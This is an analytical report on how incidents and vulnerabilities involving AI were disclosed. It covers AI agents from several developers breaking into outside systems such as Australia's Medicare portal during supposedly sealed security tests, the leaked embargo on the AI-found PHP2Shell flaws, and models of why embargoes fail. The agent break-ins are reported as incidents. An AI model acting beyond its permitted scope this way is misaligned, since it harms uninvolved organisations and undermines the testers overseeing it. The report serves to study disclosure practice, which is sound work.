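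OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity authority, the same day. The prime minister's office heard the news nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

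Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare breach on 23 September, SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He had already complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how long the company took to notify Australia, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*.

The public learned of the break-in 97 days after it happened, counting dates in Australian time. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days before telling Australia, and the government took another 14 days to tell the public. Albanese had good reason to complain about the 29 days, but his own government also lost time, partly because OpenAI had reported the break-in through a channel meant for bug reports.

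### What separate announcements cost

The owner of the website that shared its name with Irregular's fictional company probably suffered most from the piecemeal disclosure. Irregular says different models attacked the site and the incident involved several of its customers. If the owner heard only from Anthropic, they might have looked for traces of Claude and missed those of other developers' models. It is unclear whether the owner received one joint warning, several separate ones or only some of them.

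Late warnings also make break-ins harder to investigate. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) advises organisations to ask whether they could reconstruct such an intrusion from their logs, and whether those logs would still exist when needed. An organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days would have had none left from April when Anthropic called in late July.

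An affected organisation can also disclose an incident itself if it knows what happened. After AI agents probed its website in October, the research group Epoch AI published *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), which named the company involved, Trajectory Labs. The two organisations that Anthropic reached about the Irregular incidents could not have done this earlier because they hadn't noticed the break-ins.

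Other developers knew more than the public. Irregular contacted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and OpenAI wrote on 4 August that Irregular had told it about related incidents at other labs. But customers depended on Irregular to tell them about the incidents. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that the buyer of a test may have no other way to learn whether its own runs used a faulty setup.

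Outsiders could see most of the pattern within days. Willison (2026) connected OpenAI's case to Irregular on 5 August, and two days later Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) linked all three developers then known. The separate announcements therefore hid Google's involvement for much longer than they hid the common cause. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that many people read the cases as four developers losing control of their models when the main problem was one supplier's mistake. The criticism is fair, though three of the four developers had already pointed to the supplier by early August.

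Anthropic received much of the early publicity. Fortune's story, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), appeared the next morning, although Claude had used an open connection in these tests and had not broken out. Google was criticised for staying quiet. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) said in its headline that Google had kept the hacks quiet "for months", which is a little unfair, since Google had known for about seven weeks. Google attracted that criticism only because a newspaper found out, so a developer that expected to keep an incident secret would still have had a reason to delay disclosure.

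Britain's AI Security Institute handled a similar problem differently. On 28 July it discovered that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had gone outside the limits of one of its tests. It told OpenAI on 3 August, and by the next day, a week after the discovery, it had published a single account covering both developers' models. A government institute can do this more easily than a company that depends on its customers, but the case shows that a tester can publish its own findings without waiting weeks for every developer.

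### Did the companies need the time?

The need to investigate is the most defensible reason to delay disclosure, and it accounts for about a week. Anthropic went public six days after finding its incidents, and OpenAI six days after hearing from Irregular, whose audit was still under way. Early accounts can be wrong or incomplete, so Anthropic promised to update its post if any details changed.

Google also investigated before telling the website owners and federal agencies, according to RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*. The investigation may explain part of the delay in notifying the victims, but not why Google didn't tell the public, since it had decided that it didn't need to announce the incidents.

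The need to investigate doesn't easily explain the 29-day delay in the Medicare case either. OpenAI had an enormous number of records to search, but it had found and recorded this incident by 12 August. It could have sent a short warning then and the details later. Anthropic had called its victims three days after finding the break-ins, with a weekend in between.

Protecting victims is a good reason to leave out names. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to identify the affected companies. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts for the same reason, but it still published the dates, the number of victims and the cause. Google could have published the same details in August. Warning victims before the public is also sensible, but Anthropic needed only three days for this, and it published before it had reached the third organisation.

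Legal exposure is harder to assess, because a company worried about being sued is unlikely to say so. Breaking into a computer without permission can be a crime, and the contracts between developers and testers may determine who pays for the damage. The parties also seem to have understood their agreements differently. Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the companies had not fully settled how the internet-connected tests would run. Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer Martin's questions about lawsuits or contact with the police. Lawyers may well have slowed some of these announcements, but legal risk did not make a long silence unavoidable, since Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same kind of risk as Google and published within a week. The statutory reporting deadlines described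 earlier mostly concern notice to governments and would not have warned the victims sooner.

Google gave a different explanation, saying that Gemini had stopped once inside and caused no damage, and that its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). 24 Chasa's *ИИ "Джемини" е проникнал в 3 компании при тестове за сигурност* reported that Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, compared the private warnings to her team's routine reports of flaws in other people's systems, even ones as simple as a weak password.

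The comparison works for the weak passwords, which the three companies could fix once they knew about them. But nobody had invited Gemini to test those companies, and the finding also included a failure in the test itself, which was supposed to be sealed but let a model into outside companies' computers. Privately notifying the victims doesn't warn other people who run such tests. Anthropic found its own three incidents because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed theirs publicly.

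## PHP2Shell: a two-month embargo that failed in its last two days

In 2026, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites whose server-side language is known, were fixing two flaws that could let strangers take over web servers. Because the flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, were not yet fixed, the maintainers had a better reason for secrecy than Google and Irregular, which stayed quiet about a fault that Irregular had already fixed. The PHP maintainers and a growing group of helpers kept the flaws secret for ten weeks, but the news got out on 20 October, two days before the planned release.

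### A weakness known since 2024

Both flaws come from what PHP does when a web request goes wrong. In the first, PHP runs out of memory while setting up the data for a request, then jumps straight to its clean-up code, which treats the half-finished data as complete. An attacker can then run commands on the server by putting the right content in a request, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). In the second, PHP keeps information about a request after freeing the memory it relies on, and a later request can pick up whatever that memory now contains.

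An attacker doesn't need a password. PHP's advisory in its *News Archive* (2026) said that every installation serving web requests was at risk. In the worst-affected setup, an attack could work before any of the website's own code ran. The maintainers rated both flaws 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

PHP's developers had known about the memory problem for two years. In 2024 the security company Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP, although the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) notes that a tight budget limited what it could cover. A developer noticed the first signs of the problem at about that time, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026). The security team tried several fixes, but its members feared releasing a bad one and were busy with other duties, so the work stalled and restarted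 for months.

They wanted a fix that wouldn't break existing websites or force PHP extension developers to rewrite much of their code, and everyone had to agree on it. Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů* reports that the PHP Foundation, which pays developers to work on the language, now plans to let the security team decide by majority. The Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

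The Foundation admitted that the delay was a structural failure. Nobody seems to have hidden the problem, and the team did not know how anyone could exploit it. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that Sagi Tzadik, a researcher at the Google-owned security company Wiz, told WIRED that no attacker could have used the flaw, "at least, not a human one".

### Three teams, two weeks

In May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a new security team, paid for by a grant from Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security. At the Foundation's request, the security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July, as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August a Calif researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol reported that an attacker could use the old memory problem to run code on a server.

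Accounts differ on when OpenAI's researchers found it. The Vanguard USA, summarising WIRED, puts OpenAI's discovery after Calif's, together with Wiz's. But ABC Color's report on the Foundation's post-mortem and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), which covers OpenAI's announcement, both say OpenAI reached the same root cause on 11 August, the same day as Calif. OpenAI reported further ways to attack PHP on 18 September, which may explain the later date.

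Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* says that Wiz began investigating on 19 August and reported its findings five days later. Wiz's finding is better evidence of rediscovery than OpenAI's, because Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme with the same tools. Infobae's *OpenAI detecta con IA dos fallas críticas de PHP* (2026) quotes Wiz as saying that one researcher using AI models had done in a week what would once have taken a world-class team months. Wiz sells security services and benefits from a dramatic story, but its dates fit the claim.

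Tom's Hardware objects that the flaws might have stayed harmless if nobody had used an AI model on them. Wiz's result weakens this objection, because a criminal group with a similar model could have done the same work whether or not Calif had. The result also gave the maintainers reason, by 24 August, to doubt that the flaws would stay secret for long.

### Who knew, and why the fix took so long

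The group started with PHP's security team, Calif, OpenAI and Wiz. Cloudflare joined to help prepare protections. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, OpenAI and its partners also contacted CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's Super Intelligence Force and some international partners. Linux distributions and companies that support old versions of PHP received the patches in advance. A few critical infrastructure operators got advice on protecting themselves. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) reported that OpenAI has since proposed a standard process for such cases.

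OpenAI said the wait was long because the work was complex and required major changes to PHP's engine. A request can run out of memory while PHP is doing almost anything, so the developers had to deal with many kinds of half-finished data. They also had to fix four supported versions and prepared source patches for three older ones. AI tools helped them check reports and group those with the same cause. Wiz used Google's Gemini model to help check the patches, according to DonanımHaber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekâsı, PHP'deki kritik açığın bulunmasına yardımcı oldu*. But the Foundation said people made every decision and worked on every patch.

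The planned release on 22 October was 72 days after Calif's report, within Project Zero's 90-day limit. Anthropic's planned 30-day default for critical flaws would have set publication for 10 September, six weeks before the fix was ready.

### From a forum post to the official release

*PHP2Shell*, by the web infrastructure company Fastly, combines the Foundation's account of the leaks with attack traffic that Fastly saw on its own network. Amazon's observations come from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. iTnews (2026) reported the researcher's post without giving an exact time.

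| Time (UTC) | Event | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | One of Amazon's decoy servers records an attempted attack | Unexplained |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers, their public identifiers, start circulating online | Leak |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the release and moves it from 22 to 21 October | Response to the leak |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working | Accidental leak |
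| 20 October, about 23:00 | Protective advice for infrastructure operators may have got out | Possible leak |
| Hours after the first post | A researcher posts alleged full details and two demonstration attacks | Leak or rediscovery |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon starts to see more attempted attacks | Attack |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first tool named after PHP2Shell | Scanning or attack |
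| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes images containing the fix | Defection |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix | Official release |

A Hacker News user called petecooper made the first public post. He gave the two CVE numbers and claimed that the flaws affected versions as old as PHP 5 and had the maximum severity of 10. He also gave a date of 22 October, which was the planned date until PHP changed it, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* counts it as another mistake.

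Petecooper later apologised. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that he is a self-employed consultant with no connection to the organisations involved. He said he wanted to warn people who follow PHP's four-week release cycle that this update was urgent. "My contact had told me there was no embargo," he wrote, adding that she had been told the same by her own contact.

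Tom's Hardware describes his post as one of the first to break a nondisclosure agreement, but by his account he had never joined one. If he is right, the breach happened at least two conversations earlier, when someone who knew the secret shared it, carelessly or on purpose. Either the warning to keep quiet wasn't passed on, or nobody ever gave it. Such a warning is easy to leave out even with ordinary tools. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), published two months earlier, points out that GitHub's form for private security reports has no field for an embargo or a disclosure date.

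At that point, outsiders knew that serious flaws existed but had no technical details. PHP moved the release forward by 24 hours, which still gave distributors some time to prepare their packages. In its notice, PHP reserved the right to release even earlier if details came out or attacks began. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) advised administrators to list every place they ran PHP and work out who would update it. CERT/CC wants everyone to publish their advice as soon as a flaw is public, but a short delay seems reasonable when outsiders know only that a flaw exists.

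Calif's video showed its demonstration attack working against several targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread. According to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), the Foundation thought the video had encouraged people to test ways of attacking PHP. Fastly saw the first tool named after PHP2Shell about eight hours later, but declined to guess what had prompted any particular tool.

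The protective advice could have revealed more than the video. Two of the workarounds in PHP's later advisory are to remove PHP's memory limit and to set a low maximum size for incoming requests. A reader could guess from these that the first flaw involves making PHP run out of memory with large requests. If infrastructure operators received similar advice, anyone who saw it would have known where to start looking for the flaw.

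The researcher's post is the hardest to classify because the researcher may have received leaked details or used an AI model to follow up on the rumour, as Anil Madhavapeddy did with cohttp. iTnews saw the page but could not get independent confirmation that the demonstrations worked.

### The Chainguard dispute

Chainguard, a software supply-chain security company, publishes ready-to-run images, which bundle a program with the other software it needs. Like other distributors, it received the PHP patches early. It published images containing the fix 6 hours and 19 minutes before that release.

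An image usually contains compiled code, which is hard to read, but an attacker can compare images built before and after the fix to find which parts of the program changed. PHP's old source code is public, so the attacker can look for the mistake in the source of those parts. This is much quicker than searching the whole engine, and AI models can help with the comparison. The PHP fix involved large changes, so attackers would probably have had more to sort through than usual.

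The Foundation accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo unilaterally. It argued that attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it, and that Chainguard had disregarded weeks of work by everyone who had coordinated the disclosure.

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's co-founder and chief executive, defended the decision on LinkedIn. According to Tom's Hardware, he said he had decided after talking to several other researchers, released the fix publicly, and told the group immediately afterwards.

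By his own account he acted deliberately, which makes this the one clear case of defection on 20 and 21 October. The evidence partly supports him. Attackers had already been probing servers for hours, someone had posted alleged details of the flaws, and an image available to everyone could protect more people than one available only to paying customers. Waiting would also have left people unprotected whom Chainguard could have protected that morning.

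However, most PHP users don't run Chainguard's images and could not use the fix for another six hours. If Lorenc thought the embargo was no longer worth keeping, he could have asked the maintainers to release the fix for everyone, and published alone only if they refused. He told the group after publishing, so they could not prepare. Consulting other researchers was sensible, but they could not speak for the maintainers, who were responsible for the release.

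The Foundation's position has a weakness too. It had reserved the right to release early, and by 07:41 it had good grounds to do so. If the images exposed users as badly as it says, it could have published the official fix soon afterwards, yet it waited until 14:00. Distributors may have needed that time to finish building and testing their packages, but the longer the Foundation waited, the more useful Chainguard's images became to attackers.

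The obvious penalty would be to leave Chainguard off the next list for early patches. Microsoft has used similar penalties in its own programme. Excluding Chainguard would protect the next embargo, but its customers, who did nothing wrong, would get their next fix later.

### An attempted attack from before the leaks

Amazon found the 17 October attempt only after the release, when its analysts searched old records. Someone using a commercial service that hides a user's internet address had targeted a decoy server that Amazon runs to study attackers. Amazon thought this pointed to malicious intent but could not explain how the person knew about the flaws.

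The known leaks all came later, so none of them can be the cause. The person may have received information from someone in the group or found the flaws independently, as Wiz did. Or Amazon may have misidentified the traffic. Fastly tested two supposed signs of PHP2Shell attacks that people were sharing. In the hour it measured, 98.6 and 99.9 per cent of the matching requests came from attacks on an unrelated React flaw. Fastly warned that counting traffic from another older campaign would make it falsely appear that PHP2Shell attacks began before disclosure. Amazon's analysts could examine the whole request, so they may well have ruled out that mistake.

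Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's executive director, told WIRED that the Foundation had not seen Amazon's research in advance and had no comment on it yet. Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay* reports that she also knew of no successful attack at that point. If Amazon is right, the embargo had failed to keep out at least one attacker before the public heard anything, and keeping the original date would have left everyone else exposed for longer.

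### Websites offline and attacks online

The Australian Signals Directorate, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, issued warnings before the fix was available. CERT-EU advised organisations to consider disconnecting vulnerable websites from the internet until they could patch. The US National Security Agency gave similar advice.

Many did so. A minister told Parliament that Britain had taken 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution while staff applied updates. Finland's state IT centre shut down several services, and the Dutch parliament's website went offline, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*.

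Cloudflare had switched on protections for its customers about nine hours before the official release. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Some of these attempts may have come from defenders. On Fastly's network, about a third of the requests from tools named after PHP2Shell carried labels such as "authorized exposure check", and those requests looked like small, harmless probes.

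Early attacks mostly failed. The security company Sophos reported a successful break-in at a customer, then withdrew the claim on 22 October after finding only scanning and failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security said in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) that most of the public demonstration attacks did not work reliably on real systems. One obstacle for attackers was a common defence that places a program's code and data at unpredictable locations in memory, but the security company VulnCheck built a demonstration attack that worked against several PHP 8.4 releases with this defence switched on.

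More serious attacks followed. Tom's Hardware reported that one group had combined PHP2Shell with Fragnesia, a Linux flaw related to Dirty Frag, to gain deep control of 25 servers apparently linked to the US government. In November, Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that the security company Dream had found dozens of compromised firewalls, and that suspected China-linked hackers had breached a network affiliated with the US government. That breach may be the same case Tom's Hardware described.

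### How much harm did the early release do?

The leaks probably did the most harm by causing shutdowns before the fix came out. Under the original plan, administrators would have learned of the flaws and received the fix at almost the same time. Some would still have taken websites offline while updating them, but they would not have had to wait overnight for PHP's release.

The leaks also gave attackers a head start of about 12 hours, if Amazon's observations are right. Chainguard can be responsible for at most the last six hours. Its images did not cause the first wave, because both Amazon and Fastly had seen attack activity several hours earlier. Someone may have used the images to improve an attack that morning, but no public evidence connects any of the reported break-ins to Chainguard's release. After 14:00 the images hardly mattered, since anyone could read the official source code.

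Distributors lost a day of preparation. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) lists fixed packages for Ubuntu, Debian, Alpine and most of the affected Red Hat versions by 22 October, the original release date. One Red Hat package, PHP 8.4 for version 9 of its system, still had no fix by then, but Red Hat might have missed that date even if everyone had kept to the embargo.

Slow patching left many more servers exposed for much longer. Censys, a company that scans the internet, first estimated that about 45.7 million of 119 million PHP installations were vulnerable. Tom's Hardware later put the number at around 29 million, a fall of about 37 per cent. Both figures are rough. Some distributors fix old versions without changing the version number, so Censys may count safe servers as vulnerable. It may also miss vulnerable ones, because 62 per cent of the servers do not report a version and many administrators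 switched off version reporting after the flaws became public.

Old software made the problem worse. Protos reported that 27 per cent of PHP websites still ran PHP 7 and another 7.7 per cent ran PHP 5, which no longer get official releases. PHP published source patches for version 7.4, and some distributors and other companies fixed older versions, but website owners would have had to find and install those fixes even if the embargo had held.

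The known break-ins also fit this explanation better. They were discovered after the fix was available, when attackers had had time to develop more reliable methods. An earlier break-in could have gone unnoticed, so Amazon advised organisations to check their records back to at least 17 October.

The two years before the embargo probably mattered more than its last two days. If the security team had fixed the memory problem in 2024 or 2025, many websites would have received the fix in routine updates before anyone had a working attack. Majority voting and a larger security team could help PHP fix such problems sooner. The Foundation has also asked for long-term funding from the hosting companies, cloud platforms and governments that depend on PHP, which is reasonable given how few people maintain it.

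PHP soon had another serious flaw to handle, but it affected only websites with an unusual configuration. On 23 October the maintainers publicly told users which setting to switch off, and left the fix for the next regular release, on 19 November. Version 8.5.13 alone fixed 18 numbered vulnerabilities, several of them critical, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. More than half of the servers exposed to PHP2Shell had still not installed October's fix.

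## Why the arrangements failed or held: the cases compared

PHP's embargo lasted ten weeks and then broke down in one evening, while Microsoft and the DNA companies kept their secret for more than a year. The seven cases differ in so many ways that no single difference explains these outcomes.

| Case | Kind of finding | Parties | Planned secrecy | First breach | Motive | Fix | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
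| DNA screening | Dangerous capability and a screening flaw | Eight organisations, later more than 40 | Until fixes were ready | None known | None | Before publication | None known |
| Mythos Preview | Dangerous capability | More than 50 organisations by launch, plus contractors | Until Anthropic's announcement | Website error, 26 March | Accident | None possible, only limits on access | None known |
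| Linux and cohttp | Software flaws, some AI-found | Maintainers and one distributor list | Five days for Dirty Frag, others unclear | Public fixes; Copy Fail's finders published it | Usual open development; unclear for Copy Fail | Incomplete or unreleased | Attacks on both Linux flaws, probes for cohttp |
| Fable 5 | Jailbreak | Amazon and Anthropic, then US officials | None published | Amazon told officials, arguably no breach | Apparently security, but Amazon had mixed interests | 1 July | Nearly three weeks offline |
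| Outside researchers | Jailbreaks | Usually one finder and one developer | Indefinite under biology bounties | Unanswered report, October 2025 | Unknown | Varies by developer | None known |
| Irregular's tests | Break-ins by AI models | Irregular, four developers and the victims | None announced | No leak; Google silent for seven weeks | Google saw no need to announce | Before 30 July | Break-ins, but none traced to the silence |
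| PHP2Shell | AI-found software flaws | At least 13 organisations, plus distributors and governments | 72 days | Post on 20 October, or an attack on 17 October | To warn others, by the poster's account | 21 October, a day early | Websites offline, later break-ins |

The number of people told in advance explains less than one might expect. The news about Anthropic's Mythos leaked through a website setting, which could have happened even if the company had told nobody. Distributors learned of the Dirty Frag flaw on the same day the embargo broke. The DNA group did start small, but it could also prepare its fixes in private, and no outsider is known to have made the same discovery.

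The size of a group is also hard to determine. About 15 people did the core work on PHP2Shell, according to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which relays a TIME report. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) lists eleven companies and projects that worked with Wiz on the response, but the list omits Calif, the Linux distributors and several governments.

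Most of the people who first disclosed a secret seem to have made a mistake or meant well. Among those trusted with an unfixed software flaw, Dan Lorenc of Chainguard is the only clear defector. He published almost 17 hours after the PHP flaws' numbers began circulating. Threatening to punish defectors would have prevented few of these failures.

Most of the documented attacks occurred in the Linux and PHP cases, where attackers had usable details before most users had installed a fix. Much of the disruption over PHP was precautionary. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) reported that European hospitals had taken websites down and that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis had shut FRED, its widely used database of economic statistics. In the Fable 5 case, the harm came from the government's order, since nobody has confirmed an attack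 that used the jailbreak.

These seven cases can't show how often embargoes fail, because the ones that hold seldom make the news. Most of Project Zero's reports, for example, end with a fix and attract little attention.

### A formula for how long a secret lasts

Suppose n organisations know a secret, and each has the same small chance p of leaking it on any given day. Suppose there is also a daily chance r that an outsider rediscovers it. The secret survives one day if none of the n organisations leaks it and no outsider finds it, which has probability (1 − p)^n × (1 − r). Over T days, when p and r are small, the chance of survival is approximately

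exp(−(np + r)T).

With invented values of 50 recipients, r = 0.01 and p = 0.0002, each recipient would leak about once in 14 years, and leaks and rediscovery would each add a risk of about 1 per cent a day. The secret would have about a 30 per cent chance of lasting 60 days and a 76 per cent chance of lasting 14. If the maintainer told only five organisations at first and the other 45 after 46 days, the chance of lasting 60 days would rise to about 46 per cent.

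Telling fewer people reduces leaks but doesn't stop outsiders from looking. Even if no recipient leaked, the secret would have a 55 per cent chance of lasting 60 days, and a lower chance if r were higher.

| Chance of lasting 60 days | r = 0.01 | r = 0.02 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 told at the start | 30% | 17% | 3% |
| Five told first, all 50 for the last 14 days | 46% | 25% | 4% |
| No recipient ever leaks | 55% | 30% | 5% |

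When r is 0.05, it hardly matters who is on the list. Cutting the embargo to 14 days raises the chance to 43 per cent even if all 50 know from the start.

The formula can't be used to set the length of an embargo because it leaves out the time needed for a fix, so it implies that having no embargo is safest. Simulations by Arora and colleagues, cited in *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* (2020), suggested that instant disclosure is not the best policy. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) reviews theoretical work on how long coordinators give maintainers before publication, and notes that the effects of this delay are not obvious, whether there is one maintainer or several.

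### Where the assumptions fail

The daily chance of a leak probably varies over an embargo. It may be highest in the last days before a release, when more people have to know because distributors are building packages, security companies are writing detection rules and someone is editing a demonstration video. PHP's embargo failed with two days left. If most of the risk falls in the final two weeks, keeping the list of people informed short before then helps less than the formula suggests.

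Leaks are also correlated. Suppose all 50 recipients used one mailing list, and the secret could leak only if someone broke into it. The daily risk for the whole group would be 0.0002 instead of 0.01, and adding a 51st recipient would not raise it. One leak can also set off others. Within hours of the first PHP post, Calif's video and a researcher's alleged full details were online. The formula covers only the first leak, so it doesn't distinguish a rumour from a working attack.

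One value of r also cannot fit every kind of finding. Eight organisations kept the DNA finding private for 400 days, although with the invented values they would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Either they were very lucky or outsiders were much less likely to repeat that work.

For software, AI tools may be raising r, as the duplicate reports reaching the Linux security team suggest. The discovery of Java4Shell, a flaw in OpenJDK, the free software that runs most Java programs, is newer evidence. A short malformed string makes OpenJDK write 62 bytes past the end of the memory set aside for the result, and a skilled attacker can build on this to take over a server. Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) reports that one of the company's researchers, working with AI, found the flaw in an hour and had a working attack two hours later, for less than $200 in AI costs.

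A cheap discovery does not prove that r is high. The researcher, Quang Luong, had experience with similar flaws, and most of the AI tool's early findings were useless, according to Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026). We also don't know how many other people had searched Java with similar tools and found nothing.

Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti* reports that a user had already described the bug publicly in June and that another developer had proposed a fix in September, which nobody merged. Calif found the bug independently on 24 October. It was therefore public for about five months without any known attack, presumably because nobody had realised how dangerous it was. A useful estimate of r would count only outsiders who understand what they have found. AI tools could raise that number by helping people find bugs and turn them into attacks.

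### When a promise is worth keeping

Some leaks are deliberate, but the survival formula treats them all as accidents. A participant that breaks an embargo on purpose may benefit now and lose its place on the list for the next embargo.

Call the one-time gain g and the value of each future advance notice v. The participant gives the next round a weight d, between 0 and 1, compared with the present one. The round after that has weight d², and so on. If the group permanently excludes anyone who defects, the defector gives up dv + d²v + d³v and so on, which adds up to dv/(1 − d). The participant therefore keeps the embargo if

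g ≤ dv/(1 − d).

Suppose each notice is worth $50,000 to a security company. If d is 0.9, the company will turn down any gain up to $450,000. If d is 0.5, perhaps because the managers expect to sell the company soon, the limit is only $50,000.

The $450,000 limit assumes that the group always identifies a defector and excludes it permanently. If the group identified only one defector in five, the limit would fall to $90,000. If it always identified defectors but excluded them for only two rounds, the limit would be $85,500.

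The two models are connected, because advance notice is worth less when embargoes often fail. If half of all future notices became useless before the planned release, v would be about half as large, and so would the gain needed to tempt someone to defect. Faster rediscovery could therefore also lead to more defection.

Someone who never receives advance notices has a v of zero, so any gain is enough to make early disclosure worthwhile. Most independent jailbreak researchers are in this position. A secrecy contract gives them something to lose, but only if they sign it. *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* also cites Nizovtsev and Thursby, who used game theory to show that full disclosure can be an equilibrium strategy, meaning that a finder has no reason to stop publishing while everyone else behaves as before. They thought the pressure this puts on maintainers might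 also improve software in the long run.

### Early patching

Chainguard risked a lot by releasing PHP's fix early, since distributors depend on advance patches. Doing so gave its users several hours of extra protection and probably earned it some goodwill. Lorenc may also have expected a light penalty because the news was already out.

After a first leak, keeping quiet protects fewer people, but publishing before the other participants still brings most of the usual rewards. This is a reason to expect more participants to break the embargo soon after a leak, including some who would otherwise have kept it.

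### Publicity and the Java4Shell post

Publicity is a harder motive to defend. On 17 November, Space Rogue (2026), a pseudonymous hacker who works for the security company Semgrep, complained in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* that somebody had published a blog post about a serious flaw about six hours early, before the maintainer had released a patch. Semgrep had received less than a day's notice and had prepared protections and messages for its customers. Space Rogue blamed security companies that treat embargoes as optional when their marketing departments see a chance for more clicks.

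He doesn't name the flaw in his account of the early post, but it was very probably Java4Shell. The Hacker News' *Oracle to Patch 11 Java Flaws Today as Critical OpenJDK RCE* (2026) reported that Calif announced that day that Java4Shell had leaked and that it would publish the details by 1 p.m. Pacific time, after Oracle's patch. Oracle, which helps maintain OpenJDK, released the fix at 1 p.m. Six hours before that was 7 a.m. in California and 10 a.m. in New York, which fits a complaint written that morning. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) noted that Calif had suffered two leaks in two months.

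It is unclear who wrote the early post or whether they had agreed to the embargo. Many organisations knew by then. Mediasat reported that, besides Semgrep, they included Google, Microsoft and the Five Eyes intelligence agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

Space Rogue was also guessing at the motive, and his own employer had just lost the chance to announce its protections on time. But he has supported full disclosure for decades and accepts breaking an embargo when attackers are already using a flaw or a maintainer is hiding one, so his complaint isn't a general defence of secrecy.

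Some theoretical work supports his suspicion. Kannan and colleagues, whom *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* also cites, studied brokers that sell vulnerability information to subscribers. They argued that a broker always has an incentive to leak, because leaks give more users a reason to subscribe. A company that sells protection against attacks could similarly benefit from a scare. But "always" seems too strong for a company that needs advance notice of future vulnerabilities, because it has to weigh the customers it would gain from a leak against the risk of being excluded from later notices.

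Space Rogue thinks the reward for publishing first is mostly imaginary. In his view, nobody outside a marketing department cares who was first, but people remember who can't be trusted, and researchers will stop inviting them. Security companies that publish early for attention evidently expect a larger reward or a smaller penalty. He notes that CISA officials publicly criticized Chainguard for releasing the PHP fix early. But criticism harms a company much less than losing early access does.

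The six hours did no documented harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* reported no known attacks as of 18 November. *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported attempts the next day but no confirmed successes. An attacker needs a different method for each application, and the flaw can be exploited only on certain processors. Still, Calif took only three hours to find the flaw and build its first attack, so a skilled attacker might have used the six hours to do harm. The post could also have helped administrators if it told them how to switch off the faulty code, which takes one start-up setting.

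### Competition and fear of liability

Competition tempts rivals to publish first, but it also gives them a reason to watch each other. A company that waits loses out when a competitor doesn't, so it may push to have that competitor excluded. The DNA companies would probably have lost by defecting, because the news stood to hurt their whole industry.

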